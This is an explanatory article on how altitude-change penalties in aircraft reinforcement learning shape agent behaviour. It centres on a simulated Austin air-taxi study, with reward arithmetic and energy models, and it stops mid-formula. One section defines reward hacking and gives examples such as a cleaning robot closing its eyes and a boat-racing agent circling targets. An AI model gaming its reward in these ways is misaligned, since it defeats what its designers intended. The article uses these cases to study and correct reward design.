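# Penalties on altitude changes in reinforcement learning for aircraft: how they shape an agent's choices, and how designers find and correct the side effects

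## Why aircraft agents are penalised for changing altitude

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Researchers have applied it to air traffic control, collision avoidance and planned fleets of air taxis, so far mostly in simulation. In many of these systems, the score includes a penalty for changing altitude. The penalty has sensible purposes, such as saving energy, but it also discourages climbing or descending to escape danger, so the trained program will be more inclined to choose other manoeuvres.

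### One aircraft, three choices

In a simple example, a small aircraft flies a fixed route through airspace divided into altitude levels, which are fixed cruising heights 500 feet apart. Every few seconds a program, called the agent, chooses one of three actions: climb one level, descend one level or hold. The information the agent has when it chooses is the state, which might include the aircraft's height, whether the aircraft is already halfway through a climb, and where nearby aircraft are. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule.

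Training adjusts it towards a higher total score. The reward function is the formula that scores each step, and the agent learns to maximise the sum of those scores over the flight, so a step that costs something now can still be worth taking. Later rewards usually count for a little less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, which makes the total

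r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* that a low discount factor (γ) makes the agent favour immediate reward, while a high one lets it give up reward now for a larger total later. Their agents use a γ of 0.99 with six-second steps, so a reward one minute away keeps about 90% of its value and a reward half an hour away keeps about 5%.

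Designers usually have several goals, so the score for a step is normally a sum of terms, each weighted by its importance relative to the others. When Carvell and colleagues train an agent to steer two aircraft past each other, they give keeping a safe distance a weight of 2.0, staying on the route 1.0, and limiting instructions to the pilots 0.3. They chose these weights by trying a range of settings and seeing which ones worked. Weights chosen in this common way reflect what produced acceptable behaviour in testing, which is not quite the same as a considered judgement of how much safety should count.

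In an invented example, an aircraft shares its level with a neighbour, and the reward function subtracts 0.1 for every step this continues. If the aircraft holds its level, the crowding will last five steps. If it climbs, the crowding ends at once, but a climb penalty (a negative term applied when the aircraft climbs) subtracts 0.3. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, holding reduces the total reward by about 0.49 and climbing reduces it by 0.3, so the agent learns to climb. Doubling the weight on the climb penalty raises the reduction for climbing to 0.6, so the agent learns to hold. The agent also learns to hold if the penalty keeps its original weight but γ is cut to 0.5, because the later steps of crowding then count for much less and holding reduces the total by only about 0.19.

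### Keeping aircraft apart

Aviation authorities set two minimum distances between aircraft, one horizontal and one vertical. Two aircraft lose separation only when they breach both minimums at once, according to SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference. The distances depend on the airspace. Carvell and colleagues use a horizontal minimum of 5 nautical miles in training. Airservices Australia, which runs that country's air traffic control, requires 1,000 feet vertically between aircraft flying on instruments in controlled airspace up to 29,000 feet, unless they are already separated horizontally. Researchers simulating air taxis use far smaller distances.

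A near mid-air collision, or NMAC, is a much closer encounter. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines it as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reported a collision hazard. Simulators can't use pilot and crew reports, so engineers count an NMAC when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces these limits to the typical size of crewed aircraft and notes that researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. It also cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs, which are used as a stand-in for collisions, would end in actual contact.

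Aircraft need to meet only the vertical or the horizontal separation minimum, which makes height especially useful. Two aircraft on crossing routes can pass one above the other with no horizontal distance between them. Airspace designers use this by assigning eastbound traffic to odd altitudes and westbound traffic to even ones. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry, also recommends only vertical manoeuvres. According to Katz and colleagues, this is because commercial aircraft generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and because a climb or descent leaves the aircraft on its route. Vertical manoeuvres are also easier to coordinate. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend, whatever the geometry, whereas the right pair of turns depends on whether the two are meeting head-on or one is overtaking the other. However, versions of the newer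 ACAS X system built for drones with weaker climb performance also recommend turns.

A penalty on altitude changes discourages the manoeuvre that airliners rely on as their last protection against a collision, so designers need good reasons for using one.

### What the charge is for

The most direct reason is to save energy. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (urban air mobility), a 2025 study of simulated air taxis over Austin, Texas, by Murthy, Gao and colleagues, estimates that each extra 500 feet of cruising height adds about 5% on average to the energy used over a whole trip. That energy is worth saving for a battery-powered aircraft on a short trip.

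In conventional air traffic control, every instruction takes up the limited attention of a pilot and a controller, as well as time on a shared radio frequency. Carvell and colleagues treat issuing the fewest instructions necessary as one of the controller's main objectives. Agents that move an aircraft in small increments issue more instructions than they need to. They may order three left turns of ten degrees where a human controller would order a single turn of 30 degrees, or order a climb one level at a time.

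Collision avoidance systems have a related problem with needless alerts. TCAS produces many of them in dense traffic, and Katz and colleagues warn that they distract pilots and reduce trust in the alerts that matter. ACAS X therefore applies small penalties for issuing or reversing advice and a large penalty for a collision. The measures in the same review include the frequency of "disruptive" alerts, which call for large changes in vertical speed that passengers would also notice. The review classes this measure under operational suitability and pilot acceptance, though, so it is at best indirect evidence about passenger comfort.

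Penalties also discourage oscillation. An agent that isn't penalised for acting has no reason to avoid tiny corrections, and it may swing back and forth indefinitely. Carvell and colleagues measured this effect for turns. Without a penalty for frequent instructions, their agent issued an average of 113 instructions to two aircraft per half-hour episode, often alternating left and right. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5. The version without the penalty also lacked a bonus for keeping the number of instructions under 30, so the drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone. A rule can also prevent oscillation. In Murthy and colleagues' system, an aircraft that has begun an altitude change must reach its target level before the agent can order another.

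Designers have long known that such penalties could interfere with safety, and they usually keep them small as a precaution. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) introduced a penalty for speed changes, which earlier work had not penalised, and specified that it should be much smaller than the safety penalty. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) has separate penalties for changing speed and changing altitude, along with a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). But comparing the sizes of these penalties overstates the influence of the safety term, because the agent incurs the penalty for a manoeuvre immediately and with certainty, while the accident that the manoeuvre might prevent is usually unlikely and some way off.

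### Telling a fault from a trade-off

When a trained agent keeps its aircraft low while traffic builds up around it, whether that is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. Researchers have several terms for the possibilities and do not always use them consistently.

The climb penalty will leave some flights more crowded than they would otherwise have been, but this may be an intended trade-off. In that case, the designers knew that climbing increases separation but uses energy, they chose weights that express how much of one they would give up for the other, and the agent's behaviour roughly matches that choice. If the designers looked at the figures and would accept them again, the penalty doesn't need correcting.

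Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward function scores and what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, calls a proxy reward (the formula used in training) misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. If the designers would rather see the aircraft climb out of a conflict, but the formula gives holding level the higher total, the formula is misspecified regardless of what the agent does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' division of such errors into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. For an aircraft agent, these could be a climb penalty with too large a weight, a penalty that counts climbs when the designers care about energy, and a separation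 term that covers too little airspace.

Reward hacking is a narrower problem, in which the agent scores well by defeating the purpose of the reward. The term became common in AI safety through Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes, and pointed out that for the agent this is "a valid strategy like any other". A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect real incidents, including a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the course. They distinguish exploits of the reward, which require a new reward, from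 exploits of the simulated world, which require repairs to the simulator, but concede that the distinction is fuzzy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total a policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

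J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A change of policy can raise the total proxy reward while lowering the total true reward. For example, a robot's owner might value three clean rooms equally but reward the robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner's true ranking is the reverse. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal exists.

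Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them assigns every policy the same value. For a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this second theorem, with a condition on how often the listed policies visit each state and action. Almost any climb penalty will therefore be hackable, because it will rank some pair of possible policies in the wrong order. This tells a designer very little about whether training will lead to the worse policy.

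*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser, more practical definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates reasonably well with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the best policy by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. For an aircraft, the reference might be the controller already in use. A new policy that flies lower and accepts slightly more crowding would then count as a trade-off rather than reward hacking, provided it still beats that controller overall on what the designers value.

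Here, a side effect is a change in behaviour that a reward term causes and its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues used "negative side effects" slightly differently, to mean damage to things the reward leaves out, such as a vase that a robot knocks over because its reward doesn't account for vases. One remedy they considered was to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, and their doubts about it also apply to altitude penalties. Such a penalty needs a baseline of doing nothing, but doing nothing can itself be harmful. Someone carrying a heavy box, for example, can't safely just stop. An aircraft holding level in front of converging traffic is in much the same position, yet a penalty on altitude changes treats holding level as the neutral choice.

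Murthy and colleagues trained one agent on energy alone, with no weight on separation or noise. Within a few episodes it stopped changing altitude, and it finished with a perfect score of zero, because the formula penalises every climb and gives no positive rewards. This behaviour matched its reward exactly, and the researchers intended it as an extreme case to compare with their other agents.

The same refusal to climb could be judged differently in an aircraft meant to carry passengers through traffic. If the designers wanted the agent to climb out of conflicts, but the reward function gives a higher score for staying at the same altitude, the reward is misspecified and the refusal is a side effect of the penalty. Calling it reward hacking would be a stretch, because the penalty was meant to discourage climbing and did. A clearer example of reward hacking would be an agent that, penalised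 for each instruction to climb, replaced several short climbs with one long one and used just as much energy. Training also sometimes settles on a poor policy, so the agent may have failed to discover that climbing would have scored better. In that case the reward function may be sound, and lowering the climb penalty would address the wrong problem.

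## An air-taxi study in which each further climb costs more

The agent that reached a perfect score by never climbing was one of many that Murthy and colleagues trained to fly air taxis over Austin, Texas. They varied the weights given to three goals: keeping aircraft apart, reducing noise on the ground and saving energy. Their climb penalty is unusual because it grows with every climb, so an aircraft receives a larger penalty for the same manoeuvre late in a flight than at the start. The results show fairly clearly how the weights affect the heights at which aircraft fly. They provide much less evidence about whether the penalty ever stops an aircraft from making a climb it needs for safety, because the researchers did not test this directly.

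### From two goals to three

The same four researchers had already built a system without an energy term. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (Murthy, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulated city and number of aircraft but scored only noise and separation, so climbing carried no penalty. Noise on the ground falls as aircraft fly higher, and when noise had a weight of 0.7 or more, the aircraft always flew at the highest level. That level became crowded, and losses of separation increased. When the noise weight was close to zero, the traffic spread much more evenly over the available levels.

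As a next step, the researchers suggested a penalty for the energy used in altitude changes. Their example was a trade-off between saving energy and reducing noise, so they probably saw the penalty mainly as a way to offset the incentive to fly at quieter levels. But the penalty would apply to every climb, including one made to avoid another aircraft.

Murthy and colleagues submitted the first version of the three-goal study on 22 August 2025. In its abstract, they reported trade-offs among the goals without ranking them. In the current version's abstract, they add that safe separation has the highest priority and that the relative importance of noise and energy depends on location, finances and public policy. Given that priority, a weighting that saves energy but leads to more losses of separation is harder to defend as an intended trade-off.

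### The simulated city

The network covers South Austin and has ten vertiports, the sites where air taxis take off and land. Nineteen two-way flight corridors connect them, and the aircraft fly between 28 pairs of origins and destinations. The five altitude levels are 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 feet. In the main experiments, 136 aircraft fly through this network on fixed routes.

The agent can only make an aircraft climb, descend or hold, not turn or change speed. At 1,000 feet the aircraft can't descend either, so climbing is the only way out of a crowded level. This makes the study useful for examining the effects of a climb penalty, although an agent that could also turn or slow the aircraft might respond to the same penalty quite differently.

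In this study, two aircraft lose separation when the straight-line distance between them falls below 150 metres. The altitude levels are 500 feet (about 152 metres) apart, so one aircraft can pass directly above another and stay outside that limit by about two metres.

The study simulates its aircraft in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. The aircraft perform much like the Eurocopter EC135, a light helicopter, but the noise figures come from simulations of a four-rotor NASA design, and the energy estimates are for an electric aircraft with tilting propellers. The study therefore doesn't predict the noise or energy use of any particular air taxi, but it can show how an agent responds when the goals compete.

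### What the agent knows and how it learns

Each aircraft runs a copy of the same policy and acts on local information. The policy receives the aircraft's height, target height, previous action and number of climbs so far, and whether the aircraft is changing altitude. For each neighbour within 2.5 kilometres, it also receives the relative height, the horizontal distance and the neighbour's previous action.

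The list leaves out the direction a neighbour is flying. From a single observation, the agent can't distinguish an approaching aircraft from one moving away at the same distance, so some of its climbs may avoid traffic that was never a threat. The list also leaves out how much of the trip remains. An aircraft about to start its final descent gains little from moving to a quieter level, but the agent can't directly observe that the descent is near.

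The number of neighbours changes constantly, but a neural network normally needs an input of fixed size. Murthy and colleagues therefore borrowed a network design from *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, the 2020 paper that introduced a penalty for speed changes. The network learns how much importance to give each neighbour and combines their information into one summary of fixed size. It then produces a probability for each of the three actions.

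The researchers trained each policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They ran five simulations in parallel and used the experience from all the aircraft to update the shared policy over 10,000 training iterations. The discount factor was 0.99.

They then tested each policy in 100 episodes. The main results use the same routes and takeoff times as training, so these results show how well the agents handled a traffic schedule they had already practised many times.

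### Three terms in one score

At each step, an aircraft's reward is the weighted sum

R = ρₙRₙ + ρₛRₛ + ρₑRₑ

where Rₙ, Rₛ and Rₑ are the terms for noise, separation and energy, and each ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the weight on that term.

The noise term depends only on height. It is 0 at 3,000 feet, where the estimated noise of a flyover is 67.5 decibels, and 1 at 1,000 feet, where the estimate is 74.1. The researchers' noise formula gives values of about 0.65 at 1,500 feet, 0.39 at 2,000 and 0.18 at 2,500. Climbing from 1,000 to 1,500 feet therefore reduces the term almost twice as much as climbing from 2,500 to 3,000. The noise term lacks a minus sign in the published formula, but the trained agents behaved as if it were a penalty.

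The separation term is

Rₛ = −min(C/10, 1)

where C measures how crowded the aircraft's level is. Only neighbours less than 150 metres above or below count towards it. A neighbour within 150 metres horizontally adds 1 to C, and this contribution falls in a straight line to 0 at 2.5 kilometres. A neighbour one kilometre away adds about 0.64, for example, which lowers the reward by 0.064 at each step before weighting.

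This formula measures crowding better than it measures danger. One neighbour about to collide with the aircraft lowers the reward by 0.1 per step. Two neighbours on the same level, each about 1.3 kilometres away, lower it by the same amount, even if neither is heading towards the aircraft. An agent that keeps traffic thinly spread can therefore score well while handling the occasional close encounter badly, so the researchers count losses of separation as well as reporting the reward.

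Climbing through traffic also lowers the reward temporarily, even when the energy term has no weight. For nearly all of a climb between two levels, an aircraft is less than 150 metres from both, so neighbours on both levels count towards C. A climb penalty may therefore not be the only reason an agent holds its level.

The energy term applies only when the aircraft climbs:

Rₑ = −0.05 × n

where n is the number of climbs so far. Descents and level flight cost nothing. It isn't entirely clear whether n includes the climb that the aircraft is just starting. The researchers refer to climbs "previously taken", which would make the first one free, but they also describe the counter as going up and then setting the penalty, which would make the first one cost 0.05. If n includes the current climb, going from the bottom level to the top costs 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, or 0.50 in total. Ten climbs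 cost 2.75, which is more than five times as much for two and a half times as many climbs.

The counter never goes down, so an aircraft that descends to avoid traffic and then returns to its old level is penalized at a higher rate for the return than for its first climb to that level. The researchers designed the penalty to limit the number of altitude changes. It is only a loose measure of energy, since their own energy estimate adds the same 5% for each extra level of cruising height.

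### Why the climb count belongs in the state

Suppose two aircraft are flying at 1,500 feet with identical traffic around them. One has climbed once, while the other has climbed five times and descended four times. The penalty for the next climb is 0.10 for the first aircraft and 0.30 for the second, but the agent would receive the same information in both cases if its input didn't include the climb count.

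An agent can't learn different responses to situations it can't tell apart. It would learn a single response suited to the average penalty for climbing at 1,500 feet, which would make it too reluctant to climb after one earlier climb and too willing after five. The standard theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A penalty that depends on past climbs violates this assumption unless the state includes a record of them, for which a single number is enough. The earlier two-goal system had no such number in its state and didn't need one, because its reward didn't depend on how often an aircraft had climbed.

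Because the agent has access to the count, it can learn to climb readily early in a flight and more selectively later, which is presumably what a designer would want from a rising penalty. But the penalty for the sixth climb is 0.30 whether the aircraft is escaping an imminent conflict or moving to a slightly emptier level, so any difference in reward between the two cases has to come from the separation term. Murthy and colleagues report altitude changes and losses of separation only for the traffic as a whole, so their results don't show whether aircraft that had already climbed many times responded less to nearby traffic.

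### How the weights changed the flying

In each set of experiments, the researchers gave one goal a weight of zero and split a total weight of 1 between the other two. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratio between the two weights matters. Moving weight from separation to energy therefore has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the separation term fixed and raising the penalty for climbs.

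An agent trained with all the weight on noise quickly learned to climb to 3,000 feet and stay there. When all the weight was on separation, aircraft spread out over the levels and had few losses of separation, but learning took longest because the agent received a useful signal only when other aircraft were near.

Every aircraft starts at the lowest level, 1,000 feet, and the energy-only agent never climbed, so the whole fleet stayed there. This low flying results from the penalty and the starting level together, not from a preference for low altitude. The agent is penalized for climbing but not rewarded for descending, so if the aircraft had started at 3,000 feet, the same penalty would have given them no reason to leave that level. A designer whose aircraft join the network at different heights should therefore expect a different pattern.

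The trade-off between energy and separation was mild. Several agents had few losses of separation and also made few altitude changes. Their aircraft stayed at 1,000 feet by default and climbed occasionally when the traffic around them became congested. As the weight on energy increased, more aircraft stayed at the lowest altitude.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use a climb penalty, because it shows that an agent can learn to climb less without giving up climbing altogether. Some of the weightings were very gentle, though. One agent had a weight of 0.95 on separation and 0.05 on energy, which reduces the penalty for a first climb to 0.0025, so it is not surprising that it still climbed. The average number of losses of separation could also be low even if, in a few encounters, an aircraft held its level because the penalty for climbing had grown. To find those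 encounters, the researchers would have needed to check, in individual conflicts, whether the agent would have climbed under a smaller penalty.

In the trade-off between energy and noise, every reduction in noise came with an increase in energy use. Agents with a heavy weight on energy kept their aircraft at 1,000 feet for the whole episode, and as the weight on noise grew, the aircraft moved up to 2,000 and 3,000 feet. They tended to choose one altitude and stay there. This makes sense because the reward penalizes a climb once, whereas a quieter altitude improves the score at every later step. A climb worth making is therefore usually worth making early, and without a separation term there is no reason to come down again.

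One of these agents, trained with weights of 0.9 on energy and 0.1 on noise, had a score that stayed near a poor value for about the first 2,000 iterations and then improved abruptly. The researchers suggest that the agent had to try a range of altitudes before it found a stable balance between two directly competing goals. Someone who stopped training early would have seen a worse policy under the same reward function and might have blamed the weights.

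These agents had no climb penalty, but some of them also failed to change altitude when they should have. With a moderate weight on noise, aircraft climbed to reduce noise, descended to avoid conflicts, and then went back up. Once the weight reached 0.2, they stayed at 3,000 feet even when conflicts persisted, and losses of separation increased.

Separation still had four times the weight of noise at that point, but the weights are misleading because the two terms run on different scales. An aircraft can move the noise term through its entire range by changing height, while the separation term reaches its maximum only with the equivalent of ten neighbours within 150 metres. Setting separation at 0.8 and noise at 0.2 therefore doesn't make separation four times as important in practice. The current abstract describes separation as the highest priority, but a larger weight isn't enough to guarantee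 that.

The threshold was very different in the earlier two-goal system, where noise became dominant at a weight of 0.7. That system subtracted 0.1 for every neighbour on the same level within communication range, whatever its distance. The newer formula subtracts the full 0.1 only for neighbours within 150 metres, so the same traffic usually produces a smaller penalty, and noise can outweigh it at a lower weight. This probably explains part of the change, but the researchers didn't compare the two formulas, and other differences may have contributed. Either way, a weight that worked with one version of a reward term can't safely be reused with another.

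### Unfamiliar traffic and untested weights

An agent that trains on one traffic schedule might memorise it. To check for this, Murthy and colleagues generated 20 random schedules, varying the number of aircraft on each route and their take-off times. They trained agents on some schedules and tested them on others. An agent trained on a single schedule averaged 0.68 losses of separation on that schedule and 0.94 on unfamiliar ones. For an agent trained on ten schedules, the averages were 1.15 and 1.02, so the disadvantage on unfamiliar traffic disappeared. Results varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

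These agents were trained with all the reward weight on separation. The researchers left out the other goals because agents trained for noise or energy behave in largely the same way whatever the traffic. That is true of an agent that never climbs, but it is less convincing for one that balances energy against separation, because its decision to climb depends on the traffic as well as the penalty. The test therefore doesn't show how an agent with a climb penalty would handle a schedule it hadn't seen, where a badly judged refusal to climb seems most likely.

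The effect of a climb penalty on an agent that balances noise against separation is also hard to predict. At moderate noise weights, its aircraft descend to avoid traffic and then return to quieter heights, and each return would incur a larger penalty than the last. The agent might respond by staying low after its first descent, which would save energy but increase noise. It might also stop descending and remain at the top through conflicts that it would previously have avoided. A penalty that applies only to climbs would then have discouraged descents made for safety. None of the reported weightings combines all three goals, so the study can't show which would happen.

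## Choosing what to charge for: climbs, feet or energy

Murthy and colleagues call their climb penalty an energy term, but its formula contains only a count of climbs. A count is a reasonable substitute if it rises in proportion to the energy the designers want to save. In the Austin study it doesn't, and changing the weight can't fix that, because a weight multiplies every climb's penalty by the same factor. If the fourth climb's penalty is four times the first's, it will remain so at any weight. Designers therefore have to choose what to penalize before they set the weight.

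### What a designer can measure

A fixed penalty per climb is the simplest option. It works well when every climb is the same size, as when aircraft move one 500-foot level at a time. But if the agent can choose any target height, a 100-foot climb is penalized as much as a 2,000-foot climb.

A penalty per foot gained avoids this problem and is consistent with the physics. The work needed to lift an aircraft is its mass times gravity times the height gained, so twice the height takes twice the work, whether in one climb or ten. In an airspace with equally spaced levels, a fixed penalty per climb and a penalty per foot are equivalent. Neither accounts for wind, speed or the energy an aircraft saves on the way down.

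Some designers penalize changes in both directions. In *Benchmarking global optimization techniques for unmanned aerial vehicle path planning*, Shehadeh and Kůdela (2025) add up the changes in a drone's climb angle from one stretch of its path to the next. They penalize these changes because abrupt ones strain the aircraft and waste energy. A drone that leaves level flight, climbs at 5 degrees and levels off again is penalized for 10 degrees of change, whether it climbs for 50 metres or 5 kilometres, so the penalty is a sensible measure of smoothness but a poor measure of energy use. A second term penalizes distance from the middle of the permitted height range, so a drone that stays high keeps adding to its penalty after it has stopped climbing.

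Fuel use depends on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The route planner in *Automated Trajectory Synthesis for UAV Swarms Based on Resilient Data Collection Objectives* (Jakaria, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) estimates more fuel for going up and less for going down, but treats left and right turns alike.

A designer with a good model of the aircraft can charge for energy directly. Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson (2026), in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees*, calculate the power that an electric drone draws as

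P = P₀ + max{(vD + mgż)/η, 0}

where P₀ is the constant draw of the electronics, v is airspeed, D is drag, m is mass, g is gravity, ż is the rate of climb and η is the efficiency of the propulsion system. Climbing makes ż positive and raises the power. Descending makes it negative, so gravity does some of the work of overcoming drag. In a steep enough descent gravity does all of it, and the power falls to P₀ but no further, because the drone can't recharge its battery on the way down. A gentle descent therefore recovers much of the energy spent on the climb, while a steep one wastes it. No count of climbs or feet can capture that difference.

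Dong and colleagues' planner looks for the route that leaves the most energy in the battery on arrival, with no separate penalty for manoeuvres. A climb into a strong tailwind can make up for the energy it uses, while a climb with no such benefit reduces the route's score by exactly the energy it uses.

This objective is harder to use in reinforcement learning, because the agent gets its score only at the end and has to work out which of its many earlier choices affected it. Discounting makes this worse, because a reward at the end of a long flight counts for very little. Dong and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their system simulates many possible routes and compares the results instead of training a policy.

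A designer training an agent could instead subtract the energy used at each step from the reward. Without discounting, those amounts add up to the starting energy minus the energy left, so the two methods rank flights that start with the same charge in the same order. Discounting can make the rankings differ. Both methods also depend on the energy model, and any error in it becomes an error in the reward.

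### What a climb costs an air taxi

Murthy and colleagues built an energy model, which they set out in an appendix, but used it to justify their penalty rather than to calculate it. The model describes an 1,800 kg aircraft and divides a trip into vertical take-off, climb, cruise, descent and vertical landing. Take-off and landing together require a minute of hovering at about 362 kilowatts, which uses 21.7 megajoules (MJ) whatever the cruising height. The aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, so each extra level adds half a minute of climbing.

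Most of the energy used in that half minute goes into lifting the aircraft. Raising 1,800 kg by 500 feet, or 152.4 metres, takes

1,800 × 9.81 × 152.4 ≈ 2.7 million joules, or 2.7 MJ.

The researchers assume that 75% of the energy drawn during a climb does useful work, so the battery must supply about 3.6 MJ. Overcoming drag raises the total to about 4.6 MJ.

Descending takes little energy because gravity helps propel the aircraft. The researchers assume that the motors run at 40% of cruising power during descent, which looks cautious. On the 10-degree descent in their model, gravity pulls the aircraft forward with more than three times the force of drag, so in principle it needs no thrust. Even at 40% power, descending 500 feet uses about 0.7 MJ, compared with about 1.2 MJ for cruising the same distance. The researchers were therefore right to leave descents out of the penalty, though a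 small credit for descending would have been slightly more accurate.

An aircraft also covers ground while it climbs and descends, which shortens its cruise. With that saving included, each extra level adds a little under 3 MJ, which accounts for the 5% average increase per level. The percentage is larger on short trips because the extra energy is about the same but the total is smaller.

### A straight line and a curve

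The table compares the extra energy with the total unweighted penalty for climbing from 1,000 feet. It covers both readings of the formula, with and without a free first climb, as well as a flat penalty of 0.05 per climb.

| Cruising height | Extra trip energy | Rising penalty | Rising penalty, first climb free | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 ft | 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
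| 2,500 ft | 15% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 ft | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Cruising at the top level takes four times as much extra energy as cruising at 1,500 feet, but it incurs ten times the penalty. If the first climb isn't penalized, neither is the first 5% of extra energy. The top level then incurs six times the penalty of 2,000 feet for twice the extra energy. The flat penalty matches the energy model at every level.

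A designer could choose a weight that makes the rising penalty right for one of these heights, but it would then be wrong for the others. For example, if the weight makes the total right at 3,000 feet, the penalty for a single climb to 1,500 feet is only two-fifths of what the energy model implies. An agent trained with that weight would be too willing to climb a single level and too reluctant to make the last climb to the top.

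The mismatch grows when an aircraft changes height repeatedly. Suppose an aircraft climbs four levels to 3,000 feet, descends one level to avoid traffic and then returns. The return is its fifth climb, so it incurs a penalty of 0.25, five times the penalty for the first. The aircraft weighs the same and rises the same 500 feet, so lifting it still takes 2.7 MJ.

The energy model can't show exactly how much energy that return should use, because it assumes that an aircraft climbs to one cruising height, stays there and comes down at the end. Agents in the study didn't always fly like that. One trained on separation and noise, with no energy term, averaged more than ten climbs per aircraft. The same formulas still give a rough estimate. Descending a level and climbing back involves half a minute of descent and half a minute of climbing, just as cruising one level higher does, so it should also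 use a little under 3 MJ. The model leaves out the energy needed to level off and change speed, so frequent changes could use more than this. But the extra energy would be about the same each time, so it would justify a larger penalty per climb rather than one that keeps rising.

### When climbing saves energy

On a long airliner flight, a penalty on climbs can increase fuel use. As a jet burns fuel and gets lighter, its most efficient height rises, so pilots climb in steps when air traffic control allows it. An agent with a fixed penalty per climb would tend to stay at its first cruising height and burn more fuel. A rising penalty would discourage the later climbs most, even though each of them can save fuel.

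An air taxi gets no lighter as its battery runs down, but it still meets less drag in thinner air. In the Austin model, this saves a little under 1% of cruising power per level. At that rate, an aircraft would have to cruise for more than 200 kilometres to recover the energy used to climb one extra level, far longer than any trip across a city. Treating a climb as a net loss of energy is therefore reasonable for Austin, but copying the penalty into a system for long-distance aircraft would be a mistake.

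Penalizing the agent for the fuel the jet burns would solve this only if the agent gave enough weight to future rewards. The jet burns the extra fuel for a climb within minutes, but the savings build up over hours. With a discount factor of 0.99 and six-second steps, most of those savings would have almost no weight, so the agent could reject a worthwhile climb even though its reward measured fuel use perfectly.

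### Balloons that use power to descend

Stratospheric balloons are a more extreme case, because some use almost no energy to climb but much more to descend. These balloons have no engines to push them sideways, so they stay near a place on the ground by moving up or down to find winds that blow in a useful direction. In the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator for training agents to do this, a balloon descends by pumping in air, which makes it denser, and ascends by letting air out. The pump needs power, but letting air out takes a negligible amount. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, accordingly set the power for altitude control at zero when the balloon ascends and above zero when it descends. A climb penalty would therefore discourage ascents, which use almost no energy, without discouraging the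 descents that use most of it.

Bellemare and colleagues (2020), who trained the best-known agent for such balloons, don't appear to have made this mistake. Their agent was for Project Loon, which used balloons to provide internet access. *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the main part of the agent's reward, which depends only on horizontal distance and so doesn't penalise moving up or down. The agent receives 1 at each step within 50 kilometres of the target. Beyond that, the reward drops to 0.4 and then halves repeatedly as the distance grows. The blogger tkukurin (2020), in notes on the Bellemare paper titled *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, also mentions a component for power efficiency. If that component follows the pump's power use, it penalises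 descents.

Energy is also more valuable at night, when the pump runs on the battery instead of solar panels. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, report that agents learned to descend in the afternoon as a way of storing energy. A balloon that uses solar power to descend before sunset can rise during the night using almost no power. A fixed penalty per unit of energy would discourage this because it would penalize the use of surplus power in the afternoon as much as the use of scarce battery power at night.

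Pasetsky and colleagues deal with this by charging for a low battery instead of for energy use. Their system plans ahead with a model and doesn't learn a policy, but its cost formula would also work as a reward. It adds the square of the balloon's distance from the target, in kilometres, to a battery term:

2,500 × [1 − σ(100(b − 0.1))]

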